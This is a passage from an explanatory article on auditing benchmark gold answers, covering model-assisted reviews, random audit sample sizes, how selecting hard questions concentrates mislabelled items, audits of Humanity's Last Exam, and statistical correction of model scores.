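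The same paper reports 98% precision for OpenAI's o1 as a reviewer, meaning that 98% of the questions it called invalid really were. This figure is almost no evidence of how well o1 finds wrong gold answers, because only about one of the 100 GSM8K questions in the test had one. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and in roughly 28 of those the fault was in the grading. On one GSM8K question, for example, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

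In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use a statistical method from school testing that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. More capable models match the gold answer more often when a question is sound, and less often when it is mislabelled. Land and Bikel fit both patterns to every question and rank the questions by how much better the mislabelled pattern fits. When they applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and response comparisons, 95% of the 200 top-ranked questions were mislabelled.

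That figure depends on GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' judgments to decide which questions were mislabelled. If those models made the same mistake as the tested ones, a correct gold answer would be counted as mislabelled. A much simpler rule, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models contradict the gold answer, reached 91.5%, so a benchmark builder loses little by skipping the statistics.

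A method that flags errors precisely can still miss many of them. By the same GPT-5.4 labels, 81% of the 874 questions that Land and Bikel's method flagged were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,000 others. That 3% still amounts to about 550 faulty questions. The method also leaves out 1,685 questions on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer, so it would miss any error that every model repeats.

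A result from Land and Bikel suggests a test for circularity. A model trained to rate other models' responses agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had seen the benchmark data in training. A benchmark builder could make the same comparison for the checking model. If an audit finds wrong gold answers, and the checking model gives those same answers much more often than equally accurate models do, its role in the check has probably raised its score.

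Reference answers that came mostly from a model need the most review. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate standard medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes, and scripts used them to calculate the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. Gemini answered each question five times, and the researchers kept an answer if at least four runs agreed.

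Physicians then recalculated 50 of the answers where the old and new values differed most, without seeing either value. They agreed with the new answer in 74% of cases and with the original in 20%. Because the researchers chose these 50 for their large disagreements, the percentages don't apply to the whole test set. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of all the original test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Using the original answers lowered leading models' scores by 16 to 23 points.

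These reviews cover mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and multiple-choice tests. SimpleQA Verified is the main example for factoid questions. Haas and colleagues compared what several models with search found against the web pages that SimpleQA's trainers had cited. For text answers, they examined the conflicts by hand. For numbers, a model that could run code tested whether every source was within 5% of the gold answer. They dropped 145 questions this way, 12% of those left at that stage. A model with search can find an old newspaper that no worker opened, so this is the best of the methods for catching a mistake in Wikipedia. A conflict doesn't show which source is right, so a person still has to decide.

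### How large a random sample has to be

Only a random sample of the agreed answers can reveal shared errors that every available model repeats. As with the smaller answers behind a long question, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *e* is the share of wrong ones. For *e* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. A builder who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so 100 clean answers put it at 3% and 1,000 put it at 0.3%. If the sample does contain errors, the limit rises:

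| Errors found in 300 answers | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Even if only 0.2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 45% chance of including at least one error. A builder who finds one should report it, along with the higher upper limit it implies for the error rate, rather than draw new samples until one has no errors.

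The rule assumes that errors occur independently. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics problems, shows how to adjust when they don't. Experts found no errors in 209 generated problems, which puts the error rate below 1.4%. But the problems belonged to 149 families, and one faulty program could spoil every problem in a family. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%. In a benchmark like MoNaCo, near-identical questions form similar groups, as do answers from the same careless worker.

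It is best to sample agreed and disputed answers separately. In the yes-or-no example from earlier sections, 79.4% of the answers are agreed and 20.6% are disputed. Suppose people check 250 agreed answers and find 4 errors (1.6%), then check 150 disputed ones and find 12 (8%). The error rate for the whole benchmark is

0.794 × 1.6% + 0.206 × 8% = 2.9%.

Dividing all 16 errors by 400 gives 4%, which is too high because disputed questions make up more of the sample than of the benchmark.

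### Two audit samples and what they could detect

ListQA has one of the better random audits. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 481 questions across all eight subject areas and both question types. They found errors in eight, or 1.7%, so the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 3.2%. At 1.7%, about 150 of the 9,045 questions would be faulty. Most of the eight had ambiguous wording.

To get the rate that low, a second annotator had to review every question. Only 39% passed without comment, 51% needed small corrections, and the researchers discarded 10%. But the auditors compared each answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, so they couldn't have noticed a mistake in the table itself.

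*MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how misleading documents affect models' answers, chose its sample in a better way. It fixed the 150 questions before anyone started checking, using a published number and a hash function, which scrambles data in a repeatable way. Anyone can reproduce the selection, and nobody could have swapped a difficult question for an easy one. Two people checked each question separately, and both approved 149 of the 150.

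The auditors' instructions were less suitable for factoid questions because the auditors could not consult outside material. They could judge whether an answer fitted the question and any text supplied with it, but a wrong date that fitted both would pass. People auditing a hybrid check need sources other than the page the worker cited.

A suitable procedure for a hybrid-checked benchmark has six steps:

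1. Finish the targeted review and make its corrections first, so that the random sample measures what is left.
2. Fix the random sample in advance, with separate parts for agreed and disputed answers.
3. Give two people each question without the gold answer or any model's answer, and have each look it up in a different source.
4. Have an experienced third person settle every difference between their answers or between either of them and the gold answer.
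5. Record whether the gold answer is false, the question is ambiguous, the sources conflict, or the answer has changed.
6. Publish the number of questions checked and the number of each kind of fault.

At MoNaCo's rate of $0.20 per look-up, having two people each check 400 questions costs $160. Careful work will cost several times that, but this is still small compared with what the hybrid check saves on a large benchmark.

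Correcting the errors in the sample doesn't improve the answers outside it. If 11 of 400 audited answers are wrong and the builder fixes them, the other 4,600 answers still have an error rate of about 2.8%. If the errors suggest a pattern, such as wrong exact dates, the builder can search the whole benchmark for it. The builder then needs a new random sample to measure the remaining error rate, because the old one no longer represents the benchmark.

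### Why hard questions have more wrong answers

Many benchmark builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong, so that the benchmark stays difficult for longer. This also keeps questions whose gold answers are wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled, and a model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly and gets 194 wrong. It is also marked wrong on the 30 mislabelled questions, assuming it doesn't give the wrong gold answers itself. The builder then keeps 224 questions, of which 30, or 13%, are mislabelled.

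If *e* is the original share of wrong gold answers and *a* is the model's accuracy on the rest, the share among the questions kept is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Wrong gold answers among those kept |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% |

If a trainer wrote down a wrong answer, the question would usually still have passed SimpleQA's difficulty test, because at least one of the four model answers would have contradicted the trainer's. The second trainer's check afterwards protected against such errors. Selecting hard questions first and then verifying them is the right order, because verification can then remove many of the wrong answers that selection let through.

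SimpleQA Verified selected hard questions both before and after its source review. When several questions were too similar or one type of answer was too common, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This preference may partly explain why they later dropped 12% of the remaining questions, when SimpleQA's own audit had suggested an error rate of about 3%. It can't fully explain the difference, because a 3% error rate would mean only about 130 faulty questions in the full set of 4,326, and they dropped 145 after they had already removed most of the set. They must also have applied a stricter standard or found faults that the first audit missed.

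After the source review, they removed another 73 questions that all the leading models had solved, which left 1,000. This can have done little harm, because even if none of the 73 contained an error, an error rate of 1% would rise only to 1.07%.

A hybrid check makes little sense if the builder then keeps only questions that the checking model gets wrong. When the worker and the model agree, the model's answer becomes the gold answer, so this filter removes the question. It also removes the errors they share, but every remaining question needed a second worker anyway. In the yes-or-no example, two workers who agree are both wrong in 0.8% of cases overall, but in 4.1% of the cases where they contradict the model.

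### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of selection on a large scale. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI chose its 2,500 questions. Contributors tested their questions on several leading models before submitting them, and a question with a short written answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test and went to expert reviewers, who were not expected to verify every solution in full.

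Selection alone could turn a modest error rate into a serious one. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and the models contradicted all of those, about 2,100 of the 13,000 selected questions, or 16%, would have been mislabelled. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, and the reviewers rejected most of the 13,000.

The builders audited two samples of 200 questions. They used the faults in the first sample to find similar ones across the benchmark, then drew a new sample to measure the result. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. Chemistry and biology did worse, and the estimate depended heavily on who was counting and how:

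| Audit | Share of answers in doubt |
|---|---|
| Builders, whole benchmark | 15.4% |
| Builders, biology, chemistry and health, several reviewers | about 18% |
| Same questions, one dissenting expert is enough | 25% |
| FutureHouse, biology and chemistry | about 29% |

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's builders reply that a single reviewer may not know the one old paper that proves an answer right. This objection is reasonable, and it is why a factoid audit has a third person settle disagreements. But scoring models on a question is risky if most experts would answer it "incorrectly" because they don't know one obscure paper.

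In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with experts and models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could fix the wording, the format or the worked solution as well as the answer, so a revised question didn't necessarily have a wrong answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

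Most of these questions aren't factoids, and the builders rejected any that a quick web search could answer. The percentages therefore don't apply to a benchmark of names and dates, where a reviewer can often resolve a doubt in minutes. The selection effect still applies, because it depends only on the original error rate and the model's accuracy.

### Correcting a model's score

Researchers can also use an audit sample to correct models' scores, even if most of the wrong gold answers stay in the benchmark. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) studies it mainly for models that grade other models, but the mathematics applies to any cheap, imperfect way of marking answers, including marking them against hybrid-checked gold answers.

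Errors in the marks may make it necessary to correct the scores. If the marks agree with the truth 97.2% of the time, a model's score can be up to 2.8 points too high or too low. Without knowing more about the errors, nobody can be sure which of two models is better if their true scores differ by less than 5.6 points.

For a benchmark of 5,000 yes-or-no questions with 400 audited at random, the correction works like this:

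1. Score the model on all 5,000 questions with the gold answers as they stand.
2. Mark its answers to the 400 audited questions again, this time against the audited answers.
3. For each of the 400, subtract the old mark from the new one, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.
4. Add the average of these differences to the score from step 1.

Suppose the audit finds that 11 gold answers, or 2.8%, are wrong. The table compares the checking model with another model whose errors are unrelated to the checking model's. Both have a true score of 85%.

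| | Checking model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 5,000 questions | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| Undeserved points among the 400 | 9 | 2 |
| Deserved points denied among the 400 | 2 | 9 |
| Correction | −1.8 points | +1.8 points |
| Corrected score | 85.0% | 84.8% |

The correction almost removes the checking model's unfair lead of 3.8 points. A real audit won't usually work out this neatly, because the number of errors in the sample varies by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is about

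√(*V*<sub>1</sub>/5,000 + *V*<sub>2</sub>/400).

Here *V*<sub>1</sub> is the variance of the ordinary marks, about 0.14 for the unrelated model, and *V*<sub>2</sub> is the variance of the differences between the new and old marks, about 0.028. The standard error is then about 1.0 point. It would be 1.8 points if the builder used only the model's score on the 400 audited questions and ignored the other 4,600. The builder would have to audit about 1,300 questions to reach 1.0 point that way.

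The saving comes from the small *V*<sub>2</sub>. The old and new marks match on 97% of the audited questions, so their average difference varies much less than the score itself.

An audit of a factoid benchmark can be reused for every model, because the benchmark's answers stay the same and a program can correct each new model's score in seconds. When people grade long written answers, they have to read every new model's answers. The audit is therefore much more worthwhile here than in most of the settings that Dorner and colleagues have in mind.

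The builder has to keep the original gold answers for the audited questions. If the builder replaces those 11 answers with corrected ones before following the steps above, the old and new marks will be identical and the correction will be zero, even though the other 4,600 questions still contain errors.

An audit of 400 answers is also too small to separate models with similar scores. The corrected gap between the two models in the table has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the audit could easily miss a true difference of less than about 3 points. If the auditors repeat a mistake from Wikipedia, they will count a wrong gold answer as right, and the correction won't remove whatever that mistake added to the checking model's score.

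### When the correction saves little

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any correction of this kind can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the imperfect marks and the true ones. However many cheaply marked questions the builder has, they can make the audited questions worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. The limit applies to every method that is right on average and uses only the marks. If the imperfect marks agree with the truth no more often than the tested model answers correctly (and at least half the time), then ρ² is at most one half, and the factor is at most 2. In other words, the correction can save at most half of the audited answers.

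This limit does not apply to the 85% model because the benchmark is more accurate than the model, with marks that agree with the truth 97.2% of the time. For a model whose errors are unrelated to the benchmark's, ρ² is about 0.81, so each audited question could be worth up to five.

This limit also applies to a model with 98% true accuracy, because the benchmark is only 97.2% accurate. On 5,000 questions, the model makes 100 real mistakes, and the benchmark marks 97 of them wrong. It also marks about 137 correct answers wrong. Most of the answers marked wrong are therefore correct, so a "wrong" mark is weak evidence of a real mistake. ρ² falls to about 0.39, and the factor to 1.6.

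For a model this accurate, the simple correction is worse than using the audit sample alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a fix, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected score and the score on the audited questions. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of marks agree. The table gives the standard errors for 400 audited questions out of 5,000:

| Method | True score 85% | True score 98% |
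|---|---|---|
| Audited questions only | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Simple correction | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |
| Weighted average | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

With the weighted average, the 400 audited questions give an estimate as precise as auditing about 1,600 would alone for the 85% model, but only about 630 for the 98% one. In practice, the weight has to be estimated from the same small sample, so the gain will be a little smaller. When Dorner and colleagues tested such methods on two existing benchmarks, the methods rarely cut the number of questions that needed auditing by more than half, and did so only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

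This limit matters for factoid benchmarks because models with search already score close to 100% on some of them. Removing wrong gold answers will help measure such models, but adding more hybrid-checked questions won't. If a targeted review cuts the error rate from 2.8% to 0.5%, the benchmark is again more accurate than the 98% model, and the largest possible factor rises from 1.6 to nearly 5.

Some newer methods accept a little bias to get a more accurate estimate from a small audit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with how often the imperfect marks miss a real failure and how often they report a false one. The audited answers set a plausible range for each of these two error rates, and the estimates must stay within it. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to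 about 30% when the researchers grouped questions by the grading model's confidence, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. A builder with only 50 or 100 audited answers may find this worth the extra complexity. With 400, the weighted average is easier to explain and probably almost as good.
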